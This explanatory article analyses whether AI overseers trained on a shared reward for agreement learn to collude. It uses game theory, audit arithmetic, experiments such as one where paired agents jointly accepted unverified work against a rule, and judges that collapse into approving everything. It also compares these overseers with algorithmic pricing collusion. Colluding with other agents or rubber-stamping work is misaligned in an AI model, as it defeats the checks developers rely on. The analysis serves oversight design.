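# When AI overseers are jointly rewarded for agreeing, do they learn to collude?

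## What are AI overseers, and when are they rewarded for agreeing?

An AI overseer is an AI system whose task is to check the work of another AI system. In software development, for example, one AI agent, the proposer, writes a change to a program. A second agent, the critic, reads the change and looks for bugs. A third, the judge, reviews the change and the critic's report, then accepts or rejects the change. The three agents may be copies of one language model with different instructions.

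The check works only if the critic reports the bugs it can find and the judge acts on the report. Rewards during training shape both behaviors. If all three agents are rewarded more when they agree, the critic may learn to pass code without examining it, and the judge may learn to accept whatever the critic passes, even if no developer intended this and the agents never communicated about it. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a proposer, a critic and a judge together on one reward for consensus. The evidence comes from partial versions of the design, such as pricing algorithms, language models that train on majority votes, and pairs of agents that review each other's work.

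### Why developers use AI to check AI

Organisations usually use AI overseers because there is so much work to check. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated reviewer at OpenAI that reads every pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code). By October 2025 it also handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, which is a reason to treat the bottleneck figure with some care. In the same survey, 82% also said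 that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it.

AI-generated changes can also be hard to review. In the same survey, 58% said they understand the intent of these changes but not every detail. An AI critic may do better with modest computation, because refuting a change can be easier than writing one. A single input on which the program fails is enough. When Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer a small fraction of the computation the code-writing model had used, the reviewer still caught a large share of the serious bugs people had already confirmed. It caught fewer of them in model-written code than in human-written code.

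Some overseers make decisions as well as comments. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a separate agent to approve or deny a coding agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, the restricted environment where it normally runs. The reviewing agent is a judge in the sense used here, and it rules on these requests in place of the user.

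OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks. They have no direct measure of this, so they count how often a review comment leads the author to change the code. This happens 46% of the time on pull requests the model wrote entirely and 53% of the time on human ones, which they take as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective. But these rates cover only the comments the reviewer makes, so they could stay the same even if it had stopped commenting on certain bugs in the model's own code.

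A critic of this kind is meant to perform an adversarial check, in which it tries to show that the work fails. Such a check consists of both an instruction to look for faults and the reward the critic gets for finding them.

### How training pays an overseer

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make outputs with above-average rewards more likely. Over many rounds, the model's policy, meaning its tendency to produce one output or another in a given situation, shifts towards the outputs that get the highest rewards. This doesn't imply that the model wants reward, and a policy can come to include a behaviour that nobody planned.

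A ground-truth scheme rewards the overseer when its verdict matches a correct answer from a source independent of the agents. For example, a developer might plant a known bug in the code and reward the critic for reporting it. This scheme is the most direct but the hardest to extend, because AI overseers are most useful where nobody already has the answer.

Under opposed rewards, the critic gains what the proposer loses, and the judge decides who wins. This is a zero-sum game, like chess. It needs no answer key, but it depends heavily on the judge. A critic that persuades the judge to reject sound code earns the same reward as one that exposes a real bug. Experiments on debate between models test how well judges resist such persuasion.

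A shared reward is one that several agents receive together. Suppose the critic and the judge each receive 1 if their verdicts agree and 0 otherwise. The table lists the critic's reward in the four cases where they agree.

| Code | Verdict of critic and judge | Ground truth | Opposed rewards | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Pass | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Sound | Fail | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Faulty | Pass | 0 | −1 | 1 |
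| Faulty | Fail | 1 | +1 | 1 |

The last column is constant, so a shared reward alone does not favor correct verdicts over incorrect ones during training. Developers can mix the schemes, for instance by adding a bonus for agreement to a reward for accuracy, and then the size of the bonus relative to the accuracy reward matters.

Each agent's reward depends on what the others do, so game theory can describe their behavior. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two agents share a reward. A generator receives a label, "correct" or "incorrect", and picks an answer to a question. A discriminator sees the answer but not the label, and guesses the label. Both earn 1 if the guess is right. If the question is where Barack Obama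 was born, the pair can settle on "Honolulu" for "correct" and "Nairobi" for "incorrect", or the reverse. Both arrangements are equilibria and earn the maximum reward.

To rule out the false equilibrium, Jacob and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as either agent moves away from the answers the language model originally favoured. This remedy is therefore about as good as the original model's knowledge. They used the game only to select answers from an already trained model, so their work shows that false equilibria exist under a shared reward, but not that training would reach them.

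In a repeated game, the same agents meet many times and can base each choice on what happened before, so they can retaliate or form habits. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists conditions under which collusion can be an equilibrium in such a game: a few actors who interact repeatedly and can observe each other, clear mutual gains, high barriers to newcomers, and a credible way to detect and punish anyone who stops colluding. Weak outside monitoring also makes collusion easier. A fixed critic and judge that handle thousands of code changes together meet some of these conditions by design.

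### Where agreement enters real training

Training most often uses agreement as a substitute for missing correct answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 answers to a question from one model, takes the most common answer as the estimated label, and trains on 32 of the samples. An answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer is rewarded whenever it is the most common. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, note that such a bias toward a wrong answer is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

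*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2025) applies the idea to agents that deliberate. Three copies of a small model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like those that agree with the second round's majority answer. Accuracy mostly rose in both sets of experiments, but neither set fully models joint oversight, because no agent has the job of finding fault and each response receives its own score. A dissenter therefore loses while the majority gains, whereas a shared reward would give all of them nothing if one dissented.

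Models trained to collaborate do not always share the same reward. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, train several language models together to solve problems through discussion, using rewards they call "aligned but not fully identical". Each answer is scored by a verifier, a separate model trained to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. For an answer in an early turn, an agent earns a weighted average of that answer's score and the scores of all the agents' later answers. With two agents, two turns and equal weights, half of an agent's first-turn reward comes from the score of its own answer and half from the average score of both second-turn answers. In the last turn, each agent earns only the score of its own answer.

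Optional bonuses in the same system take the majority into account, but they reward correctness. An agent gains a bonus for moving from a wrong answer to a right one, whether the majority was right or wrong, and loses one for abandoning a right answer to join a wrong majority. Majority voting picks the final answer after the discussion and does not affect the reward. The verifier is the weak point, since any error in its estimates becomes part of what the agents learn to maximise. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) gives its collaborating agents no direct reward for consensus. In preliminary experiments mentioned in a footnote, a consensus signal often reduced correctness.

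*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest in form to the three-agent arrangement. One language model plays a proposer, a solver and a judge. Its proposer writes questions and its solver answers them, so the solver corresponds to the proposer in the coding example. The question-writer earns one third of its reward for the question's quality, as scored by the judge, one third for difficulty, and one third for correct formatting. Difficulty equals 1 minus the solver's average score from the judge, so it rises when the solver does badly. The solver earns half its reward from the judge's score and half from formatting. The judge is rewarded only for formatting, and gets the full reward if its output contains exactly one readable score, whether high or low.

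The three roles do not share a reward. The question-writer's and solver's rewards are partly opposed, and the judge is not rewarded for approving. Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided a pure contest, because rewarding difficulty alone could push the question-writer towards unsolvable questions. The setup is still relevant to joint oversight because the judge has no ground truth to check against and all three roles run on the same weights. An update that raises the solver's scores therefore also alters the model that does the scoring, and could change the judge's leniency even though leniency isn't directly rewarded.

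### Four explanations for the same verdict

Suppose that the critic and the judge both approve a code change. This could happen in four ways. In honest agreement, both examined the code and reached the same conclusion on the evidence. In correlated error, both missed the same bug because they share training, data or cues. In the third case, the judge was fooled into accepting bad work by the proposer or the critic, perhaps with a convincing but false explanation. The fourth is collusion, which Idowu and colleagues describe as a coordinated departure from prescribed rules to gain an advantage at the expense of others. Collusion is explicit if the agents agree on it through messages, and tacit if each adapts to the other's conduct without such an agreement.

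No single test separates all four, but each pair has an observation on which the two explanations predict different results.

| Pair | Observation that separates them |
|---|---|
| Honest agreement and correlated error | Compare the verdicts with ground truth. Correlated error leaves overseers wrong on the same items more often than independent mistakes would. |
| Honest agreement and a fooled judge | Compare the verdicts with ground truth. A fooled judge's mistakes cluster where it received misleading arguments. |
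| Honest agreement and collusion | Plant faults that the overseers are able to find, under normal working conditions. Honest overseers report them. |
| Correlated error and a fooled judge | Have the judge inspect the work without the other agents' arguments. A fooled judge improves, while a shared blind spot remains. |
| Correlated error and collusion | Test copies of the same models that never had the joint reward or the shared history. A blind spot appears in them too. |
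| A fooled judge and collusion | Show the judge decisive evidence of the fault. A fooled judge changes its verdict. |

Correlated errors are common and can arise without any incentive to agree. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven model families decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes by a standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391). Shared difficulty does not account for this correlation. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items with similar levels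 of annotator disagreement, none of 10,000 shuffles produced so high a correlation.

Discussion can make models even more likely to be right or wrong together. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and Kumar (2026) compared debating agents with agents that reflected alone for the same number of rounds. They found that longer debates brought lasting consensus and a higher correlation between the agents' correctness. A search of verdict records for suspicious agreement will therefore find plenty of it among models that were not rewarded for agreeing.

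*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) shows how comparison groups can help distinguish collusion from a built-in blind spot. In its experiment, two agents checked each other's work on code. A rule allowed each agent to accept the other's work only on the basis of its complete activity log, but the logs were always too large for the message channel, so the rule required both agents to reject. Each agent earned points when its verdict matched the true quality of the work, not for agreeing. Accepting usually earned points, and pairs came to accept together, breaking the rule. Pairs of the same models that never received a reward did this in none of their episodes, which is evidence against a built-in blind spot.

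Cahyono then let complete logs through and planted faulty work. Agents that had been accepting unverified work now accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, so they could recognise bad work when they could see it. But this planted-fault test alone would have made agents with a record of joint rule-breaking look honest, because it removed the obstacle that had made breaking the rules advantageous.

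The same experiment classifies the start of joint acceptance as explicit or tacit, depending on whether the agents agreed to it in their messages. Of 45 pairs in which joint acceptance became established, 9 started with such an agreement, for example a proposal to accept whenever the conclusions seemed reasonable, and the other 36 started without one.

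## Why might a shared reward favour approval over honest checking?

Suppose a critic and a judge separately examine the same code change. A fraction f of all changes is faulty. Each overseer gets a private signal, good or bad, which is right with probability q. The two signals are independent given the true state of the code, so this game leaves out the correlated errors of real models. Each overseer then approves or rejects the change, and both earn 1 if their verdicts match and 0 if they differ.

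Economists call this payment rule output agreement and study it as a way to pay people for grading essays or labelling images when nobody has the right answers.

### The agreement game

An honest overseer approves after a good signal and rejects after a bad one. If each overseer is right with probability q, two honest overseers match when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability q² + (1−q)². At q = 0.8, this is 0.68. Two overseers that approve everything always match, so an honest pair receives about a third less reward.

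Honest reporting could still survive if neither overseer gained by abandoning it alone. Take an overseer with a bad signal and an honest partner. Rejecting pays at least as well as approving only if the partner is at least as likely to have a bad signal as a good one. The probability of two bad signals is fq² + (1−f)(1−q)², and the probability of a bad signal for this overseer and a good one for its partner is q(1−q). For any q above one half, the first is at least as large as the second only when

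fq ≥ (1−f)(1−q), which simplifies to f ≥ 1−q.

In words, bad signals must come from faulty work at least as often as from sound work. The same steps for a good signal give f ≤ q. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium only if f, the share of faulty work, lies between 1−q and q.

When most work is sound, this condition easily fails. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty and q = 0.8. An overseer gets a bad signal on 80 of the faulty changes and 180 of the 900 sound ones. An honest partner approves 16 of those 80 and 144 of those 180, or about 62% of the 260. Approving after a bad signal therefore earns a higher expected reward than rejecting, even though the partner is honest and the two have not coordinated. If one overseer switches to approving everything while its partner stays honest, the match rate rises from 0.68 to 0.74.

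Rare faults are a problem for accuracy rewards too. In this example, an overseer that earns 1 for every correct verdict would average 0.9 by approving everything and 0.8 by reporting honestly. But a developer with ground truth can correct this by rewarding caught faults more. Honest reporting becomes the best policy once a correct rejection earns 2.25 times as much as a correct approval.

Agreement rewards have another problem, even when faults are common. At f = 0.3, honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is approving everything, because the only way to match a partner that always approves is to approve. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) prove in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* that always approving and always rejecting are both equilibria of output agreement, whatever the distribution of signals. Approving everything still earns a reward of 1, compared with 0.68 for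 honest reporting.

### How learning drifts towards approval

Training changes a policy gradually, and in this game each step towards approval increases the reward for the next. At f = 0.1, approving after a bad signal matches an honest partner 62% of the time. Once the partner approves half of the changes that give it a bad signal, the match rate rises to 81%.

In *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes simulated a population whose members gradually move to strategies with higher payoffs. The two types of item were equally common, and signals were right 80% of the time for one type and 90% for the other, so honest reporting was an equilibrium. Some runs in which at least half of the population began honest still ended with everyone giving the same report. The simulation is much simpler than training a neural network,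 but both reinforce behaviour that earns more reward.

Honest reporting is harder to sustain when overseers have a finer signal. Suppose that each overseer forms a numerical score and passes work above a fixed bar. In Frongillo and colleagues' main example, the score is a common quality term plus private noise, both normally distributed around zero. If the bar is 0.1, an overseer whose score is 0.11 is supposed to pass the work, but its partner will pass it with a probability of only 0.48, so failing it earns a higher expected reward. As overseers near the bar switch, the effective bar rises, which gives those slightly above the new bar the same reason to switch, until everyone fails everything. If the bar is below zero, most work clears it, and the same process lowers the effective bar until everyone approves everything. Honest reporting is an equilibrium only when the bar is exactly zero,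 and any small error starts a shift towards one of these extremes.

This result depends on how the scores are distributed. If they fall into separate clusters, some informative equilibria can be stable. Overseers might therefore be more likely to keep checking honestly on code that either plainly works or plainly crashes than on code full of borderline cases.

Overseers can also agree without checking and still produce a normal-looking mix of verdicts. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, note that a grader can see an essay's length and formatting at a glance. Similarly, if two code reviewers reject exactly the changes that lack comments, they match every time but learn nothing about bugs. Gao and colleagues prove that for any payment rule that only compares reports with one another and doesn't require knowing how the signals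 are distributed, there are settings where checking takes effort and everyone earns more by reporting an easily seen cue.

Shnayder and colleagues cite one experiment in which paid online workers coordinated on uninformative reports and another in which they apparently did not. The researchers suggest that coordination was harder in the second because it offered many possible reports. Overseers who can only approve or reject have just two, so they may find it easier to coordinate.

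So far, joint rejection has counted as a match. But if the proposer is one of the three agents that must agree, it in effect votes for its own work, so they can agree only by approving. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested a version with a proposer and a judge but no critic in *Soft-SVeRL*. One language model wrote responses and judged whether they met each item on a checklist, and its own approval supplied the reward. Training could therefore raise the reward by improving the responses or by loosening the judgement. Over 400 steps, the measured reward rose, but the model's score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. Dash and colleagues attribute the fall to "always-yes collapse", in which the judge approves almost everything.

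They stabilised training by adding labelled examples, recent outputs that the judge had clearly passed or failed, and a penalty for yes-verdicts on responses that had failed overall. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps. Because the labelled examples supplied ground truth, this result does not show that agreement alone can keep a judge honest.

Collapse is also hard to reverse by continuing the same training. *Sci-CoE* (2026) describes a solver whose reward is the share of checks that accept its answer. If every check accepts everything, all answers earn the same high reward, which no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The paper therefore treats diverse, discriminating checks as necessary. Collapse can also favour rejection. In a *CoVerRL* (2026) experiment, a verifier trained without a balance of positive and negative examples came to reject nearly every answer,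 right or wrong.

### How many audits would make honesty pay?

Some payment rules make uninformative agreement less attractive by discounting matches that would occur by chance, but they can't eliminate it if the overseers can coordinate in advance. Jurca and Faltings, in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014), prove that when agents settle their reports before seeing any signals, no payment rule has honest reporting as its only equilibrium. An audit changes the incentives by comparing a verdict with ground truth.

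Suppose a developer audits a fraction a of all cases and fines each overseer 10 whenever an audit finds that both approved faulty work. With f = 0.1 and q = 0.8, if both overseers approve everything, each earns 1 − 10 × 0.1 × a, or 1 − a, on average. Two honest overseers both miss a fault with probability 0.2² = 0.04, so each earns 0.68 − 0.04a. Honest checking therefore earns more when 0.96a exceeds 0.32, which means auditing more than a third of all cases.

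The required audit rate is inversely proportional to both the fine and the share of faulty work. A fine of 100 lowers it to one case in thirty. If 1% of changes are faulty and the fine is 10, no audit rate is high enough, because approving everything would still earn 0.9 even if every case were audited.

This calculation compares only joint payoffs, so it doesn't show that each overseer would stay honest if it could change its strategy alone, or that training would lead to honesty. At audit rates between one third and three eighths, for example, an overseer with an honest partner still earns more by approving everything. Overseers that reject everything also avoid the fine and earn the full 1, so the developer would need to penalise rejecting sound work as well.

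The required audit rate is so high because of the agreement reward. Suppose the developer drops that reward and pays a flat amount for unaudited cases. In audited cases, each overseer loses 10 for approving faulty work and 1 for rejecting sound work. If checking costs nothing, honest reporting is then the best policy at any audit rate above zero, whatever the partner does. Gao and colleagues prove a more general version for a large set of agreement-based rules: paying on audits alone never requires more audits than adding audits to such a rule. With audit-only pay, the audits only have to make honest checking worthwhile for each agent individually, whereas under an agreement reward they must also outweigh the incentive to match a partner that isn't checking.

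Training can lead to a bad outcome even with an accurate judge, if it rewards the judge for work that is easy to judge. *$V_1$* (2026) trains one model to write and score solutions, and rewards scores that match ground truth. It warns that training the verifier on pairs of wrong solutions can lead the generator to produce empty solutions, which the verifier easily and correctly marks as wrong.

### Why sellers need threats and overseers do not

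Much of the evidence on tacit collusion between algorithms comes from pricing, where the incentives differ. Suppose two sellers earn 10 each at high prices and 5 each at low prices. If only one undercuts, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. The table compares this pricing game with the agreement game at f = 0.1 and q = 0.8. The joint scheme is high prices for the sellers and blanket approval for the overseers. A seller departs from it by undercutting, and an overseer by checking honestly.

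| | Two sellers | Two overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the joint scheme | 10 each | 1 each |
| One departs | 15 for the one that departs, 2 for the other | 0.74 each |
| Both depart | 5 each | 0.68 each |

In a single round, each seller earns more by undercutting, whatever the other does. High prices can last only if the sellers meet repeatedly and undercutting brings retaliation. Suppose undercutting once leads to low prices in every later round. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Keeping prices high is worth 10/(1−δ), and undercutting is worth 15 + 5δ/(1−δ). Keeping prices high is at least as profitable when δ is at least 0.5. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues derive the same threshold in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003) for two identical sellers that split a market equally.

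Overseers with a fully shared reward have no incentive to abandon blanket approval, because one that starts to check honestly lowers its own reward from 1 to 0.74. Blanket approval therefore needs no threat, patience or memory of earlier rounds, and it can earn the higher reward even when the overseers are strangers who interact only once.

Adding members also makes collusion harder for sellers, but it can make blanket approval more attractive to overseers. With n identical sellers, the threshold that Ivaldi and colleagues derive is 1 − 1/n, so it rises from one half with two sellers to two thirds with three. If a panel of overseers is rewarded only when all of them match, the rate at which honest panels match falls from 0.68 with two overseers to 0.52 with three and 0.33 with five, while blanket approval still earns 1.

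Pricing experiments are therefore a demanding test of whether algorithms can learn to coordinate. Learning algorithms that reach high prices without communicating have solved a harder problem than the one overseers face under a fully shared reward, so a failure to reach high prices is weak evidence about overseers. Remedies that work in pricing experiments may not work for overseers either. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that patient, similar language-model sellers sustain high prices and that some differences between sellers weaken the effect. But a remedy that works by making retaliation less credible won't help when overseers don't rely on retaliation.

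The comparison with the sellers is closer if the reward is only partly shared. Suppose each overseer also earns a private bonus of 3.5 for every faulty change it rejects. This example ignores joint blanket rejection, which a developer would notice quickly. Two overseers that approve everything still earn 1 each. If only one checks honestly, it earns 0.74 for matches and 3.5 × 0.08 = 0.28 in bonuses, or 1.02 in total, while its partner earns 0.74. If both check, each earns 0.96. These payoffs have the same order as the sellers' payoffs, and sustaining blanket approval now requires a threat of punishment and a discount factor of at least one third.

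Pricing evidence applies most directly to the narrow range of bonuses between 3.25 and 4, where the pair gains from blanket approval but either overseer would gain by checking alone. Below 3.25, neither gains by checking alone, so blanket approval sustains itself. Above 4, both earn more by checking than by approving everything.

### When the supervisor colludes with the supervised

A judge's job is similar to a critic's but different from a proposer's. The economist Jean Tirole modelled a relationship like the one between judge and proposer in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper published in revised form in 1986. In his model, a principal hires a supervisor to gather information about an agent. In one example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the principal can see only that the parts arrive. A production engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are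 faulty.

If the engineer and the worker cannot make secret transfers, the principal can pay the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie, and base the worker's pay on the report. If they can, the worker can offer the engineer something in return for a favourable report. The two then choose whichever report gives them the most in total and divide the gain. In this extreme case the report carries no information, and the principal would do better not to hire an engineer. The engineer regains some value if the principal can also observe an outcome that depends on quality. Tirole notes that the hidden transfers are mostly not money, and that long relationships make them easier to enforce.

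A collusion-proof contract removes the gain from hiding evidence by ensuring that the supervisor and the agent together earn at least as much when the supervisor reports a fault as when the supervisor conceals it. If a reported fault costs the agent 6, the agent would give up to 6 for silence, so the contract must pay the supervisor at least 6 for reporting it. If half the value of any favour is lost in the transfer, 3 is enough. The 1986 model assumes that the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it. Without that assumption, the same payment would encourage false accusations. In code review, an input that makes the program fail can serve as evidence that the supervisor cannot invent, because anyone can run the program on it.

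Opposed rewards only just meet this condition. The critic's and the proposer's rewards always add up to the same total, so silence gives them nothing extra to share. A shared reward for approval violates the condition, because both lose when the overseer reports a fault. The proposer also has no need to bribe the overseer, since the developer already rewards the overseer whenever the proposer succeeds. Breaking up long relationships might weaken a coalition that depends on trust, but it would not remove this incentive.

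A supervisor can also agree not to look for faults. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to include an agent who pays the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. They find that the principal can ignore this possibility when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Otherwise, a reward for reporting faults must also cover the cost of looking for them.

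## How do pricing algorithms reach high prices without communicating?

In theory, competing sellers can keep prices high only if undercutting brings retaliation. In simulations, pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error reach high prices without exchanging messages or being told to collude. Researchers disagree about whether these algorithms have learned to retaliate or have just failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. The answer affects how far the results apply to AI overseers, because agents that coordinate through incomplete learning don't need to threaten retaliation.

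### How two algorithms learn to price

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two firms that sell similar but not identical products, each of which costs 1 per unit to produce. In each round, the firms' algorithms simultaneously choose one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Customers then buy one of the products or neither, and each algorithm sees its own profit and both prices. If the firms competed only once, each would charge about 1.473, while a monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.925.

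The algorithms use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that stores its estimates in a table. Each algorithm remembers both prices from the last round, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations, or states. For every state s and price p, the table holds Q(s, p), an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging p now and the best-looking prices afterwards. After each round, the algorithm updates one of these 3,375 entries, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

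new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the next state]

The discount factor δ is 0.95. The learning rate α, which sets the weight of the latest observation, is 0.15 in the main experiment. Suppose the old entry is 6.0, the seller earns 0.32, and the highest entry in the next state is 6.4. The term in brackets is 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.4 = 6.4, so the entry rises to 0.85 × 6.0 + 0.15 × 6.4 = 6.06. The entries for the 14 prices the seller did not charge stay the same.

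To learn about other prices, the algorithm has to try them. It picks a price at random with a probability that starts at 100% and decays exponentially, to about 67% after 100,000 rounds and under 2% after a million. Otherwise it charges the price with the highest estimate. A session ends when neither algorithm's preferred price in any state has changed for 100,000 rounds. This typically takes hundreds of thousands of rounds or more, which would take years if prices changed every few minutes.

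Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with an index of profits:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit index is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. It averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions. In this market a seller earns about 0.22 per round at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price, so an index of 0.85 corresponds to a profit of about 0.32 per round. Varying the learning rate and the speed at which exploration decays left the index between 0.70 and 0.90. The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

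These results may not apply to the software that firms use. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that most such experiments rely on Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms widely use it to set prices.

### What happens after a forced price cut

To find out why neither seller undercuts the other, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of sellers that had finished learning and forced one to cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round. That seller then went back to its learned policy. The other responded by cutting its own price, and in most cases both prices were back at their old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the seller forced to cut its price lost more in later rounds than it gained at first.

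The researchers interpret this as learned punishment. Part of their evidence is that after small price cuts, both sellers went even lower before prices recovered. They argue that a system simply returning to its resting point would not first move further away. This argument is weaker for a lookup table than for a physical system, because neighbouring entries in a table can prescribe very different prices.

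Prices also depended on the conditions that make punishment possible. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that future profits mattered little, the index fell to 0.16. Sellers without memory, which cannot respond to a rival's last price, also earned only modest extra profits. Up to 0.12 of the index can arise only because the 15 available prices do not include the exact competitive price, so the sellers settle on the next one up.

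### Does the reaction deter undercutting?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same market, then switched learning off to examine the finished policies. Their index uses prices instead of profits, and its mean was 0.668, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775. Two sellers that both charge 1.775 would score about 0.87 on the profit index, so the prices closely match the original ones. The forced cut had a similar effect. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92%.

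They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival again cut its price, from 1.78 to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered as they had after a cut. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same pattern. The result shows that the reaction is not specific to undercutting. It does not rule out punishment, because a strategy that punishes every departure from the usual prices could behave the same way.

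The recovery is also weak evidence of punishment. Once learning stops, each combination of last-round prices leads to exactly one next combination, so the two tables determine the path that prices follow from each of the 225 states. In 914 pairs, every path ends at the same combination of prices or the same repeating cycle, so prices return after any disturbance. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs, which also returned faster. Calvano and colleagues had seen similar behaviour, with every state leading back to the usual prices in 92% of sessions, and took it as a sign that cooperation restarts reliably. Their reading is also possible, because a punishment that ends in forgiveness would lead back to the usual prices too.

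The forced-cut test considers only one price cut followed by a return to usual pricing, so it can't show whether the sellers deter more profitable kinds of undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable policy against each partner's fixed table. Such a policy can cut prices repeatedly and exploit the partner's predictable reactions. It raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already using one. On this evidence, prices stayed high because the sellers never tried the deviations that would have earned them more.

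This is the strongest evidence against learned deterrence, though it seems to conflict with the original finding that about half the sessions reached an equilibrium along their usual path. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original calculation checked only one price change at a time. A series of changes can be profitable even if no single change along the usual path is. Their own pairs trained for a fixed two million rounds, so some policies may not have settled. When they trained five more pairs until the policies were stable, as in the original experiment, the average gain from the best deviation was smaller, at 10.4%.

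In another test, each trained seller faced a scripted opponent that kept prices high until it was undercut, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the sellers undercut it. This shows that the sellers had no general policy of respecting threats. It is weaker evidence of how they treated their own partners, since they had never met this opponent in training and could no longer learn.

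### Why trained sellers fail with strangers

A trained seller's strategy might sustain high prices with many partners, or only with the one it trained with. To find out which, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different training runs, still with learning switched off. The runs used the same market and rules and differed only in their random events. Across 2,000 new pairings, the price index averaged 0.134, compared with 0.669 for the original partners. This means the average price fell from about 1.78 to 1.53, not far above the competitive price.

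Strangers whose original pairs had settled on the same price did no better together, with an average of 0.138, so the problem was not simply that strangers were used to different prices. The averages cover all 225 possible starting states. Two sellers used to the same price could stay there if they started there, but from most other starting states they evidently do not reach it, because each seller's responses to unusual prices fit those of its old partner.

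The result depends on whether the algorithms keep learning after they are re-matched. Calvano and colleagues had also re-matched their sellers, but let them keep updating their tables. The profit index first fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose again. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original learning time, at a somewhat lower index. This test measures how quickly a new pair can rebuild coordination, while switching learning off shows how well a seller's existing strategy carries over to a new partner. If the algorithms continue to learn, changing partners once may therefore disrupt high prices only temporarily.

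The collapse in prices among strangers shows that the coordination depends on the particular pair, but it doesn't prove that the original partners never punished each other. Each seller could have learned to punish any departure from its own pair's usual prices. Two strangers used to different prices would then set off each other's punishments, and prices would also collapse.

This dependence is not inevitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Eschenbaum and colleagues found a similar collapse in a version with 20 prices, but that prices stayed high after a change of partner when each seller could remember only its own last price. A policy that depends less on the partner's behaviour is disrupted less when the partner changes.

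### High prices without memory or threats

Some algorithms reach high prices in settings where punishment is impossible. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) simulated two firms with identical products, a unit cost of 2 and a monopoly price of 10. The firm with the lower price won all the customers. The algorithms had no memory of past prices and gave no weight to future profits. They started with estimates of the profit from each price that were higher than any profit they could earn, so they tried one price after another as each earned less than estimated. In 100 runs, the median final price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06.

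The researchers then let the algorithms calculate, after each round, what every other price would have earned. All 100 runs ended at 2.13, one of the two competitive outcomes on their list of prices. When the algorithms could use only the fact that demand falls as prices rise, final prices still fell to between 2.03 and 3.84.

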